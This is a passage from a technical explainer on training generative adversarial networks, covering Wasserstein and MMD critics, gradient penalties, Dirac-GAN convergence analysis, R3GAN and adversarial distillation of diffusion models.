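The generator now receives the slope of T with no multiplier, so the usefulness of the gradient depends on the class of functions from which T is chosen. If T may be any function with values between −½ and ½, the result is the total variation distance, which is also an f-divergence and is constant when the distributions do not overlap.

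The Wasserstein distance limits how steep T may be. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, which is why people also call it the earth mover's distance. A duality theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives it the form of a contest between scores:

W(P, Q) = max over f with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| of ( E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)] )

Functions that meet this condition are 1-Lipschitz. If the permitted slope is K instead of 1, the maximum is K times W.

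Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses functions built from a kernel k(x, y), a fixed measure of similarity such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − y|²/2). The class contains every function whose norm, in the space of functions that the kernel generates, is at most 1:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of ( E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)] )

The best f is proportional to an output's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to generated samples. With this function in place,

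MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from the data and y and y′ from the generator. Developers can calculate this from samples without training a critic, although they have to choose the kernel. In 2016 Nowozin and colleagues judged the published results slightly worse than those of GANs.

The simplest case that distinguishes all these measures has every real example at 0 and every generated example at θ. The squared MMD is then 2 − 2exp(−θ²/2), and its slope with respect to θ is 2θ exp(−θ²/2).

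| Measure | Value at θ = 1 | Value at θ = 5 | Slope at θ = 1 | Slope at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| KL, either direction | infinite | infinite | none | none |
| Pearson chi-squared | infinite | infinite | none | none |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared MMD, unit Gaussian kernel | 0.79 | 2.00 | 1.2 | 0.00004 |

MMD saturates almost completely at a distance of five kernel widths, even though it is an integral probability metric. A kernel five times as wide would raise its slope at θ = 5 to 0.24, but lower it at θ = 0.1 from 0.2 to 0.008. Only the Wasserstein distance gives a usable slope at every distance, but that slope stays at 1 however close the generator comes to the data, so with a fixed step size of 0.1 the generated point would end up jumping back and forth across the data.

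Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, showed that the Wasserstein distance between the parallel lines of the previous section equals the gap between them. They proved that, for any standard feedforward generator, the distance is continuous in the generator's parameters and differentiable almost everywhere. Neither property holds in general for JS or KL. They also proved that the gradient of the distance can be computed from the slope of the best critic, with the critic held fixed. They concluded from this that developers can and should train the critic to its optimum, which is the opposite of the advice for a saturating discriminator. When they trained a discriminator and a critic to the optimum on two bell curves, the discriminator saturated and the critic became nearly a straight line.

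### Limiting the critic's slope

An ordinary neural network can have a slope above 1, so Arjovsky and colleagues clipped the critic's weights. After each critic update, they reset any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest limit. This keeps the critic's slope below some maximum K that depends on its architecture, so the critic estimates the Wasserstein distance only up to an unknown factor. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", because a wide range makes the critic slow to train and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in deep networks.

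Some arithmetic shows why the clipping range is so hard to choose. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, whose weights all have size 0.01, can multiply a signal by 5.12 if the weights share one sign, but by at most about 0.45 if their signs are random. Ignoring the nonlinear functions between layers, twelve such layers multiply a signal by up to 325 million in the first case and by less than 0.0001 in the second. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) measured the gradient in twelve-layer critics on a two-dimensional spiral. At each of three clipping ranges, it either grew or shrank exponentially as it passed back through the layers.

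Clipping also makes the critic too simple. In other toy experiments by Gulrajani and colleagues, clipped critics trained to the optimum reproduced only the crudest features of the optimal critic. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) gives a reason: among clipped networks with rectified linear units, a very common type of layer, only an extremely small set of functions reaches the steepest slope that clipping permits, and the optimal critic is almost never one of them.

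Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

λ E[ (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)² ], with λ = 10

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a generated one. The penalty uses these lines because the optimal critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that join each generated point to the real point it should move to. The optimal matching is unknown, so in practice the penalty uses random pairs. It also limits the slope only softly. If the data sit at 0, the outputs sit at θ and the critic has a constant slope s between them, the best s is 1 + θ/(2λ). With λ = 10, that is 1.05 at a distance of 1 and 3 at a distance of 40. The generator's gradient therefore grows slowly with distance but does not vanish or explode.

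To test reliability, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random architectures and trained each on small photographs with both the standard GAN objective and the penalised Wasserstein one. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score exceeded a threshold. This score uses a classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the images are. At a threshold of 5, both methods succeeded on 42 architectures, only the Wasserstein version succeeded on 147, only the standard GAN succeeded on none, and both failed on 11. They warn that they designed the set to show where their method works. The Wasserstein version also differed from the standard GAN in both its loss and its added slope penalty, so we can't tell from this test which change mattered. For equivalent architectures, they found that the two objectives produced samples of comparable quality.

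The penalty acts only at the points it samples. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that a finite training run leaves much of the space unchecked, and the critic may be steep there when the generator arrives. (The R1 and R2 penalties, which later became common, act at the real and generated samples themselves and push the slope towards zero.)

Spectral normalisation limits the slope everywhere. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) divides each matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer can stretch a signal by a factor of more than 1. The slope of the whole network is at most the product of these factors, so it is also at most 1, provided the nonlinear functions between layers don't stretch the signal either. *A Brief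 Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) notes that the method adds almost no computation, because the weights change slowly and an estimate of the norm carries over from one update to the next.

The resulting bound proves only that the discriminator's slope cannot explode, although *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026), an engineering paper that still uses the method, credits it with preventing both exploding and vanishing gradients. The slope can still be very small. If each of twelve normalised layers halves the relevant signal, the slope is about 0.0002. *Penalty Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) makes a related criticism, that the normalised discriminator may struggle to tell good samples from poor ones, though that paper proposes a rival method.

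### Adding noise to the inputs

Before turning to the Wasserstein distance, Arjovsky and Bottou proposed keeping the JS divergence and adding random noise to both the discriminator's real and generated inputs. Noise spreads each distribution over the whole space, so the two overlap and the divergence can have a gradient again. They showed that with Gaussian noise, the gradient moves each generated sample towards data points, especially nearby and probable ones, and away from other generated samples.

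The noise has to be about as large as the gap between the data and the outputs. With the data at 0 and the outputs at 10, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 produces the two bell curves again, with their minimax gradient of about 0.0000045. A standard deviation of 10 raises the gradient to about 0.04. But noise that large also hides every smaller detail, so developers would need to reduce the noise as the generator improves.

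Arjovsky and Bottou add that the generator must also train on noisy versions of its outputs. Without noise, its outputs lie on a surface with zero volume. The discriminator's errors on that surface do not affect the discriminator's loss, but the generator's training searches only that surface and would find them.

They then proved a bound that connects the noisy JS divergence to the Wasserstein distance between the original distributions:

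W(P, Q) ≤ 2√V + 2C √JS(P + noise, Q + noise)

V is the average squared length of the noise, and C is the diameter of a ball that contains both noisy distributions. The first term accounts for the noise added to each distribution, which moves it by at most √V in Wasserstein distance. The second term bounds the distance between the noisy versions. Reducing the JS divergence between the noisy distributions therefore also lowers an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the original ones, even though the discriminator never estimates that distance.

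The bound is often too loose to be useful. Two distributions inside a ball of diameter C are at most C apart, so the bound adds nothing unless the JS divergence between the noisy distributions is below 0.25, against a maximum of 0.69. For 64 by 64 colour images with values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value makes the bound's first term 22, while the largest possible distance between two images is 111. Strictly, the bound also doesn't cover Gaussian noise, because no ball can contain it. The bound explains why matching noisy distributions is a sensible aim, but it doesn't determine how close the images will be.

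### Does the Wasserstein distance explain the results?

Arjovsky and colleagues attributed the stability they observed to the Wasserstein distance, and reported that the critic's loss tracked sample quality during training. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) argue in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* that the critic's estimate is far from this distance, and that training would go worse if it were close.

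They first took two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs and used a linear program to compute the exact distance between them, 41.21. They then trained critics on them with the gradient penalty for 300,000 updates, under a range of settings, and divided each critic's estimate by its steepest measured slope. The resulting estimates were about ten times too small. In ordinary training the critic gets perhaps five or ten updates before the generator moves, so its task is much harder. Even with two-dimensional data, where the distance is easy to estimate, the true value at the end of training was 6.92 times the normalised loss.

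A critic can misestimate the distance and still give the generator a gradient in a good direction, so this experiment alone is not conclusive. Stanczuk and colleagues therefore also tried the c-transform, which accurately estimates the distance between a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. On photographs of faces, the c-transform produced blurred images, while the gradient penalty produced realistic ones despite its poor estimates. The gradient-penalty loss did not fall as the samples improved, contrary to what Arjovsky and colleagues had reported for clipped critics.

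One explanation is that a batch represents a distribution badly. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that bringing the error below 0.1 for a normal distribution in 20 dimensions would take more than 10²⁰ samples. Some researchers estimate that common image collections have roughly this effective dimension. The error would also give a perfect generator a higher loss than one that produced the same blurred face every time, because random batches of real faces were on average further from another batch of real faces than from a batch that repeated the average face.

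Bellemare and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradients of the batch distance are biased, a result Stanczuk and colleagues restate. Suppose 1% of real images contain some feature, and the generator's only parameter θ is how often it produces that feature. The true distance is |θ − 0.01|, which is smallest at the correct frequency. But about 53% of batches of 64 real images do not contain the feature, so the median batch frequency is 0. The average of |θ − batch frequency| is smallest at that median, so gradient descent on the batch distance would drive θ to 0, and the generator would never produce the feature. Bellemare and colleagues showed that for every batch size, some pair of such distributions has a gradient bias of at least 0.27, where the true gradient has size 1. The bias matters less for an ordinary critic, which keeps its parameters from batch to batch and never fits a single batch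 exactly.

Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the face experiment with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the distance that needs far fewer samples, and the images stayed blurred, so batch size is not the whole problem either. The images were blurred even when an exact calculation replaced the trained critic. The remaining possible cause is that the distance compares images by adding up squared differences between pixels. By this measure, a photograph and a slightly altered copy can be further apart than two photographs of different things. Stanczuk and colleagues think a convolutional critic with a rough slope limit produces better-looking samples because it compares images more flexibly. Their objection concerns pixel distances and leaves open how a Wasserstein distance over better image features would perform.

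The slope limit might explain the stability if the distance does not. Fedus and colleagues had already found that a slope penalty made −log D training about as good as Wasserstein training. On a small two-dimensional task, Stanczuk and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN and a Wasserstein GAN with a discriminator built so that its slope cannot exceed 1. Both learned a mixture of eight clusters better than with their usual discriminators. They also cite a much larger comparison by Lucic and colleagues, *Are GANs Created Equal?*, in which no loss was consistently best and the ordinary GAN could match the penalised Wasserstein GAN with well-chosen settings. Both findings make sense if a slope limit mainly widens the range of settings that work, which is also what the test with 200 architectures measured.

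The line discriminator from the previous section shows that limiting the slope of the logit can help even when the loss has no theoretical connection with the Wasserstein distance. Without a limit, its logit kept getting steeper. If the slope cannot exceed 1, D never falls below 0.38 at the generated point, which is a distance of 1 from the data. The two gradients then settle at 0.38 and 0.62, no matter how long the discriminator trains.

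The loss still matters when the gap is large compared with the limit. At a distance of 40, the same discriminator can bring D down to 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the minimax gradient vanishes again. The gradients of −log D and the Wasserstein critic both stay close to 1.

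## Why can training cycle or diverge even when the gradients are usable?

The Wasserstein critic and the −log D loss both give the generator a usable gradient when its outputs are far from the data. Training can still fail because the evaluator changes as the generator does. A single model that follows its own gradient in small enough steps keeps lowering one loss, so it cannot return to an earlier position. When two models train against each other, a step that lowers one model's loss may raise the other's. No common function has to decrease at every step, so the pair can move in a loop.

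### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies this problem in a GAN with only two parameters. All the data sit at 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator's logit for an input x is ψx, so ψ is its slope. The paper calls this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0.

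If a high logit means "real", as before, the value function is

V = log σ(0) + log(1 − σ(ψθ))

The discriminator moves up the gradient of V and the generator moves down it. With very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

θ′ = ψσ(ψθ), ψ′ = −θσ(ψθ)

(Mescheder and colleagues give the logit the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of travel.)

Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The generated output lies to the right of the data, so the discriminator makes its slope negative and the generator moves left. The slope keeps getting steeper while the generator is on the right, so it is steepest when θ reaches 0. The generator matches the data exactly at that point, but the slope moves it past them. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the generator overshoots the data again from the left.

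The squared distance from the solution, θ² + ψ², changes at the rate 2θθ′ + 2ψψ′. The two terms, 2θψσ(ψθ) and −2θψσ(ψθ), cancel, so the parameters circle the solution forever at a constant distance.

Near the solution σ(ψθ) is about ½, so the rates become θ′ = ψ/2 and ψ′ = −θ/2. The matrix of these coefficients has rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0). The real part of each eigenvalue λ is the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation. The eigenvalues solve λ² + ¼ = 0, so λ = ±i/2 and the motion is rotation with no decay.

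Gradient descent on a single function can't rotate like this near a minimum, because the two off-diagonal entries of its matrix are the same second derivative, and a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. In the Dirac-GAN, these entries have opposite signs because the generator minimizes the function that the discriminator maximizes.

Finite steps turn the circle into an outward spiral. If both models step at once, they move along a tangent to the circle and end up outside it. A step of size h multiplies the distance from the solution by about √(1 + h²/4). For h = 0.2, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and a full turn takes about 63 steps, so the orbit grows by about 37% per turn. With h = 0.1 it still grows by 17% per turn, and Mescheder and colleagues proved that it grows at every learning rate. When the two models took turns instead, the orbit stayed roughly the same size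 and showed no sign of converging.

Near the solution, the gradients here point away from the data half the time, even though each is exact for the current discriminator and none vanishes or explodes.

### Which losses converge?

Mescheder and colleagues compared training methods by checking whether training with small updates converges to the solution when it starts nearby. The result can depend on whether the data are spread over the whole space or lie on a lower-dimensional surface within it, as images probably do.

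| Method | Data spread over the space | Data on a thinner surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN loss, no penalty | converges | need not converge |
| Wasserstein, limited slope | need not converge | need not converge |
| Wasserstein, penalty pushing the slope towards 1 | need not converge | need not converge |
| GAN loss with noise on the inputs | converges | converges |
| GAN loss with a penalty pushing the slope towards 0 | converges | converges |

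Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved the positive result for the original loss in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*. Their main proof assumes that the generator matches the data at the solution, that the discriminator's logit is zero on all the data, and that nearby generators have the same support as the data. The Dirac-GAN violates the last condition because any change in θ moves the generator off the only data point.

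Spreading out the data in this example can make training converge, but only if the learning rate is small enough. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the generator moves the centre of an identical bell curve. A sloping discriminator then misjudges examples on both sides of the centre, so training on its own loss reduces its slope. For s below about 1.4, the eigenvalues have real part −s²/4, and the orbit shrinks. But simultaneous steps converge only if the learning rate h is below 2s², which is 0.02 when s is 0.1 and only 0.0002 when s is 0.01. Adding noise of standard deviation s to both the real and the generated points of the Dirac-GAN has the same effect, so the noise that Arjovsky and Bottou proposed to repair the divergence measure also damps the rotation.

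The Wasserstein critic has a different problem, which is that it can't reverse its slope quickly enough. The slope must stay between −1 and 1, and the best slope jumps from one limit to the other as the generator crosses the data. But the critic's gradient has size |θ|, the generator's distance from the data, so it is tiny just after the crossing. At θ = 0.01, with steps of 0.2, the critic would need 1,000 updates to reverse its slope, and developers usually give it about five per generator update. Within the slope limits, each simultaneous step of 0.2 enlarges the orbit by 2%. Mescheder and colleagues stress that their result concerns a fixed number of critic updates, and that training might converge if the critic were kept exactly optimal.

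Gulrajani and colleagues' gradient penalty does not make the Dirac-GAN converge, because it pushes the slope towards 1 or −1 even when the generator already matches the data. Their method still works well on images, which Mescheder and colleagues found surprising. They suggest that training may circle the solution closely enough to give good pictures, or may reach a different kind of equilibrium, where the discriminator's score peaks along the data. The Dirac-GAN can't have such a peak because its discriminator is a straight line. Adding an x² term to the logit gives the original loss stable solutions without any penalty. The Dirac-GAN therefore proves that GAN training can cycle, though other GANs may not.

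With the −log D generator loss, the eigenvalues are still ±i/2, but the continuous motion slowly spirals inwards. Training for about four times as long halves the distance to the solution. The outward drift from finite steps eventually cancels this inward motion. By a rough calculation, simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.2 would settle into an orbit about 0.6 from the solution.

### Penalising any slope at all

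When the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat, but nothing in the Dirac-GAN's loss makes it flat. The same gap exists for data on a surface in a larger space, since the loss does not control the discriminator's slope at right angles to the surface. Mescheder and colleagues closed it with two simple penalties, using a for the logit:

R1 = (γ/2) E[‖∇a(x)‖²] over real data

R2 = (γ/2) E[‖∇a(x)‖²] over generated data

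Both are simplified versions of a penalty that Roth and colleagues derived in 2017 as an approximation to adding noise. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so each penalty equals γψ²/2 and adds −γψ to the discriminator's update. The rates near the solution become

θ′ = ψ/2, ψ′ = −θ/2 − γψ

The eigenvalues now solve λ² + γλ + ¼ = 0, which gives

λ = −γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1)

Any positive γ gives both eigenvalues a negative real part, so the orbit decays. At γ = 0.2, simultaneous steps of 0.2 reduce the distance by about 1.5% per step on average; without the penalty, they increased it by 0.5%. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears and the distance eventually falls by about 10% per step. At γ = 5 the penalty keeps the discriminator's slope so small that the generator approaches the data at only 1% per step. If γ is below h/4, the penalty is too weak to cancel the outward drift of finite steps.

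Mescheder and colleagues extended this example's result to general GANs, including those whose data lie on thin surfaces. Either penalty alone makes training converge near a solution if the generator can match the data, the learning rate is small, and the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data.

Mescheder et al. also trained GANs on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and on face photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Without a penalty, the generated images quickly lost variety, while the R1 penalty made training stable. On two-dimensional data, where they could measure the distance to the true distribution, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than no penalty. The advantage was much clearer on the difficult image sets.

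### Three other ways to damp the cycle

The two models can be given separate learning rates. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved that this can lead to a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither model can improve by changing slightly on its own. If the discriminator learns much faster, the generator is always trained against a nearly optimal discriminator, so its task resembles ordinary optimisation. The proof assumes that the discriminator converges when the generator is held fixed. This assumption fails in the Dirac-GAN, because the discriminator can always improve by making its slope steeper whenever θ is not 0. Learning rates α for the generator and β for the discriminator change the eigenvalues to ±(i/2)√(αβ), which still have no real part. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate rates did not help on this example.

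Separate learning rates help once there is some damping. With R1, small simultaneous steps converge if the penalty weight γ exceeds α/4, where α is the generator's learning rate, whatever the discriminator's rate. Slowing only the generator therefore lets a weaker penalty work. The result may still be poor, because a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the global one, as Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019) point out in *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*.

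Optimistic gradient steps change the update instead of the loss. Each model uses twice its current gradient minus its previous one. If the gradient has been turning, this extrapolates the turn by one step, so each model's update partly accounts for the other's next step. In the Dirac-GAN near its solution, each optimistic step of size 0.2 shrinks the orbit by 0.5%, almost exactly as much as an ordinary step enlarges it.

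Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proved that a method of this kind converges in two-player zero-sum games where the loss is linear in each player's parameters. Ordinary gradient descent cycles in these games. They also built an optimistic version of Adam, a standard optimiser, and reported better Inception scores than with ordinary Adam when training a Wasserstein GAN on small photographs. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not linear in their parameters. Researchers have since tried optimistic updates on process reward models, which score each step of a written solution.

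The third method, replay, addresses forgetting. Suppose a generator produces one kind of bad image until the discriminator learns to reject it, and then switches to another kind. The discriminator no longer trains on the first kind, so later updates may undo what it learned, and the generator can switch back. Developers can prevent this by storing old outputs and mixing some into each discriminator batch.

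Replaying old generated points does not damp the rotation in the Dirac-GAN. Near the solution, a linear discriminator's updates depend only on the average position of the generated points it is trained on. Old points make this average lag behind the generator, and the delay makes the orbit grow. Replay should therefore help most when the discriminator is flexible enough to detect separate faults at once, and when the cycle is caused by the discriminator forgetting earlier ones.

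### What a local result promises

The convergence results of Nagarajan and Kolter and of Mescheder and colleagues are both local. In both, if training starts close enough to a good solution and takes small enough steps, it will approach that solution, and the error will shrink by at least a roughly constant factor per step. Training therefore can't cycle endlessly near that point, as it does in the Dirac-GAN.

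But they do not establish how large the surrounding region is or whether training will reach it. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their conditions allow bad equilibria elsewhere. Both analyses also cover only plain gradient steps, whereas developers usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient using its recent history. The main results assume that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, which a real image generator probably can't.

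### R3GAN as a test of the theory

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tried to build a simple modern GAN, called R3GAN, on this theory. They combined R1 and R2 with a relativistic loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed in 2018. The discriminator compares a real image x with a generated image y and minimises

−log σ(a(x) − a(y))

This loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, with the real image always taking the place of the preferred answer. The generator is trained to reduce the discriminator's advantage.

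The comparison is meant to keep the outputs varied. An ordinary discriminator may separate all real images from all generated ones with a single boundary. The generator can then lower its loss by moving every output just across that boundary, even if the outputs cover only part of the data. A single boundary is not enough when the discriminator scores each output relative to a particular real image. Sun and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the relativistic loss has no bad local minima of this kind, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the right answer. In the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss gives exactly the same circles as the original loss. Huang and colleagues therefore added the penalties and adapted Mescheder and colleagues' proof to show that either penalty gives local convergence.

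They then trained small networks on Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They used a classifier to count how many of these combinations the generator produced.

| Loss | Penalty | Combinations produced | KL divergence from even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R1 | training diverged | – |
| Relativistic | R1 | training diverged | – |
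| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Both runs with R1 alone diverged early, although under the local theory R1 should be enough. With the relativistic loss, varying γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. In each failure the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues explain that early in training the generated images are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images hardly affects the discriminator's slope at the generated images, where the generator gets its gradient. The slope can't differ between real and generated images in the Dirac-GAN, because its discriminator has the same slope everywhere. R2 made training stable, and the relativistic loss restored the missing variety.

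R1 alone does not always fail. Huang and colleagues also removed the many special features of StyleGAN2, a face generator, while keeping R1, and it still trained stably on faces. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a classifier finds in real and generated images and is lower for better results. In short training runs on 256 by 256 face photographs, removing the special features raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network architecture then lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement therefore came from the architecture. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the architectural changes possible, but they did not report results for the final architecture with the old loss, so the size of that contribution is unclear.

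After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels it scored 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model. EDM runs its network 79 times to build each image, while R3GAN runs its network once. StyleGAN-XL scored better than both, at 1.52, but its discriminator uses a classifier already trained on ImageNet, which can lower the FID without making the images look better to people. R3GAN's recall, a measure of variety, was 0.59 on the same data, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

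They claim that a GAN with this loss needs none of the usual tricks, but training still needed careful settings. The final penalty weight γ ranged from 0.005 for small photographs to 15 for large face images, and each run began with a weight ten times larger. Applying the penalties only once every eight batches, a common way to save computation, slightly worsened the FID on photographs and made training fail completely on Stacked MNIST. A common setting of Adam also made the ImageNet models unstable.

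Other researchers have since adopted R3GAN. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate embryo images and cites its stability as a reason for choosing it. But this study applies R3GAN to a new kind of image, and an independent repeat of the Stacked MNIST comparison would better test whether the two penalties and the relativistic loss have the effects that Huang and colleagues attribute to them.

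## What happens now when image and video models are trained through a differentiable evaluator?

Most leading image and video generators are now diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random noise and remove a little at a time, typically running the same network for 25 to 50 steps. Their basic training needs no learned evaluator. Developers add one afterwards, using a discriminator to compress the many steps into one, or a reward model to push the generator towards pictures that people like. In both cases the output is a smooth function of the generator's parameters, so developers can use the pathwise gradient.

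### One-step generators

One way to compress a diffusion model is to train a one-step copy to reproduce its outputs with a squared-error loss. The copy usually can't match every output, and its pictures come out blurred. Many developers therefore add a discriminator, which scores each picture only on whether it looks real. The method is then called adversarial distillation.

In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a generator through a discriminator. Each had about 8 billion parameters and was built from the same pretrained diffusion model. The discriminator compared the generator's outputs with real images and videos, and the generator used the −log D loss. Adversarial training collapsed when it started directly from the diffusion model, so they first trained a one-step copy that produced blurry outputs and started from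 that.

They also wanted the R1 penalty, which pushes the discriminator's slope on real data towards zero. But R1 puts a gradient inside the loss, so training on it means differentiating that gradient again. The standard software for very large transformers (the network design behind most current language and video models) did not support this. That included the tools that split a model across processors, save memory by recomputing intermediate values, and speed up attention. Lin and colleagues replaced the penalty with

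(a(x) − a(x + n))²

where a is the discriminator's logit, x is a real example and n is a little Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation s in every coordinate, the logit changes by roughly the slope times n, and the average of the square is s²‖∇a(x)‖². This is R1 up to a constant factor, and it costs one more forward pass. A single draw of noise gives a rough estimate, with a scatter about 1.4 times its average, but this matters little with batches of about 9,000 images.

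Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced images of flat colour. The updates must have moved the generator in a bad direction, because without them it would have kept making the blurry pictures it started with. The gradient may have been steep and uninformative, or it may have been tiny, as a perfect discriminator suggests, until the optimiser rescaled it.

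The penalty prevented this collapse, but image quality still began to fall after 350 generator updates, so Lin and colleagues kept the model from that point. Human raters compared its one-step images with those the original model made in 25 steps. They preferred the one-step images on visual fidelity by a margin of 37 percentage points, but preferred the originals on structural correctness by 13. For video, the one-step model led by 10 points on fidelity and trailed by 39 on structure. *SeedVR2* (2025) applied the same approach to restoring damaged video, with approximate versions of both R1 and R2. It reports no loss of variety and attributes this to the damaged input, which already determines much of what the output must show.

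Starting from a pretrained model seems to matter a great deal. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, trained transformers from scratch on ImageNet with R3GAN's combination of a relativistic loss, R1 and R2, using the noise approximation for both penalties. Training diverged at all three penalty weights they tried, with an FID above 170 after 20 epochs. They think the generator drifts because the adversarial loss doesn't determine which noise should become which image. If two noise values produce two images, swapping the images leaves the output distribution unchanged. They added a loss on the squared distance between each noise input and its output, which favours one assignment over the others, and the FID after 20 epochs fell to 54. This loss also pulls outputs back towards noise, so its weight has to shrink during training. The FID after 100 epochs was 8.5 with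 a shrinking weight, compared with 29.4 with a constant one.

The discriminator's gradient also varied in size with the architecture, the initial weights and the penalty, which made it hard to balance against the new loss. Lin, Yang and colleagues divided the gradient by a running average of its size. This controls its magnitude but can't improve its direction. Their largest standard model reached an FID of 2.38 with one-step generation, although they list vanishing gradients as a limitation. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) likewise notes that these models depend on gradient penalties, altered discriminator inputs and discriminator resets to limit the problem.

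Li, You and Huang (2026) report more detailed stability tests in *ROAD*. They turned SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator using only an adversarial loss. Their discriminator passes each image through a frozen, pretrained image encoder, mixes the encoder's features using random weights, and feeds them to small trained networks called heads. The heads return many logits, for different parts of the image and different depths of the encoder.

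| Discriminator | Best FID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer heads | training collapsed |
| Heads with a limited slope | 14.54 |
| Limited slope, random mixing redrawn every 5,000 steps | 12.08 |
| Limited slope, redrawn mixing, penalty on every logit | 11.03 |

The collapse in the first row is consistent with a known gap in spectral normalisation, which limits only the weight matrices. Standard attention combines parts of the input according to products of their features, so its slope can grow without limit as those features get larger, even when the weights are limited. Li and colleagues therefore also normalised the features before multiplying them and capped the scale of the result.

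The last row concerns how to apply R1 to a discriminator with many logits. The usual method averages the logits and penalises the slope of the average. If two logits have slopes of 10 and −10 with respect to some pixel, their average has a slope of zero, so the penalty is zero even though the generator's loss depends on each steep logit separately. Penalising the average squared slope gives 100 instead. Computing every slope separately would be slow, so Li and colleagues gave each logit a random sign and differentiated the sum once. In this example, the squared slope of the sum is 0 when the signs agree and 400 when they differ. It averages 200, or 100 per logit, which matches the average squared slope.

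With redrawn mixing, the pooled penalty reached an FID of 12.08 and the penalty on every logit reached 11.03. The noise approximation from the video work was worse, at 14.49. The approximation may therefore reduce quality where the exact penalty is feasible, though this test used a much smaller discriminator. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025), which used a similar discriminator with many logits, found that R1 helped considerably but that too large a weight could cause a numerical explosion.

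Redrawing the mixing addressed a fault that did not show in the discriminator's own statistics. With fixed mixing, image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly declined, while the gap between the average logits of real and generated images stayed high and nearly constant, at about 5. When Li and colleagues took a saved discriminator and replaced only its random mixing, the gap fell to about 0. They also trained simple classifiers on the mixed features, which were worse at recognising generated images under the original mixing than under a new one. The generator had apparently corrected only the differences that the original mixing exposed. Randomly altering the discriminator's inputs, the usual treatment for overfitting, hardly improved the best FID. The fault looks more like a misleading gradient than a vanishing one, and it arose even though the discriminator was still training.

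Li and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by the same FID they report, which favours ROAD in the comparison with published models. The closest competitor had an FID of 15.23. On a reward model trained on human preferences, ROAD scored 28.58, below Hyper-SDXL's 29.97, but Hyper-SDXL's FID was three times as high. Other developers still combine several losses. *One-Forcing* (2026), a one-step video model, supplements another distillation loss with a discriminator trained on real videos, and removing the discriminator lowered the quality.

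### Sending a reward back through the sampling steps

A neural network that scores images as a reward model also provides a gradient. In 2023, ReFL, AlignProp and DRaFT used this gradient to fine-tune diffusion models. Each generates an image, scores it with a frozen reward model and differentiates the score with respect to the generator's parameters.

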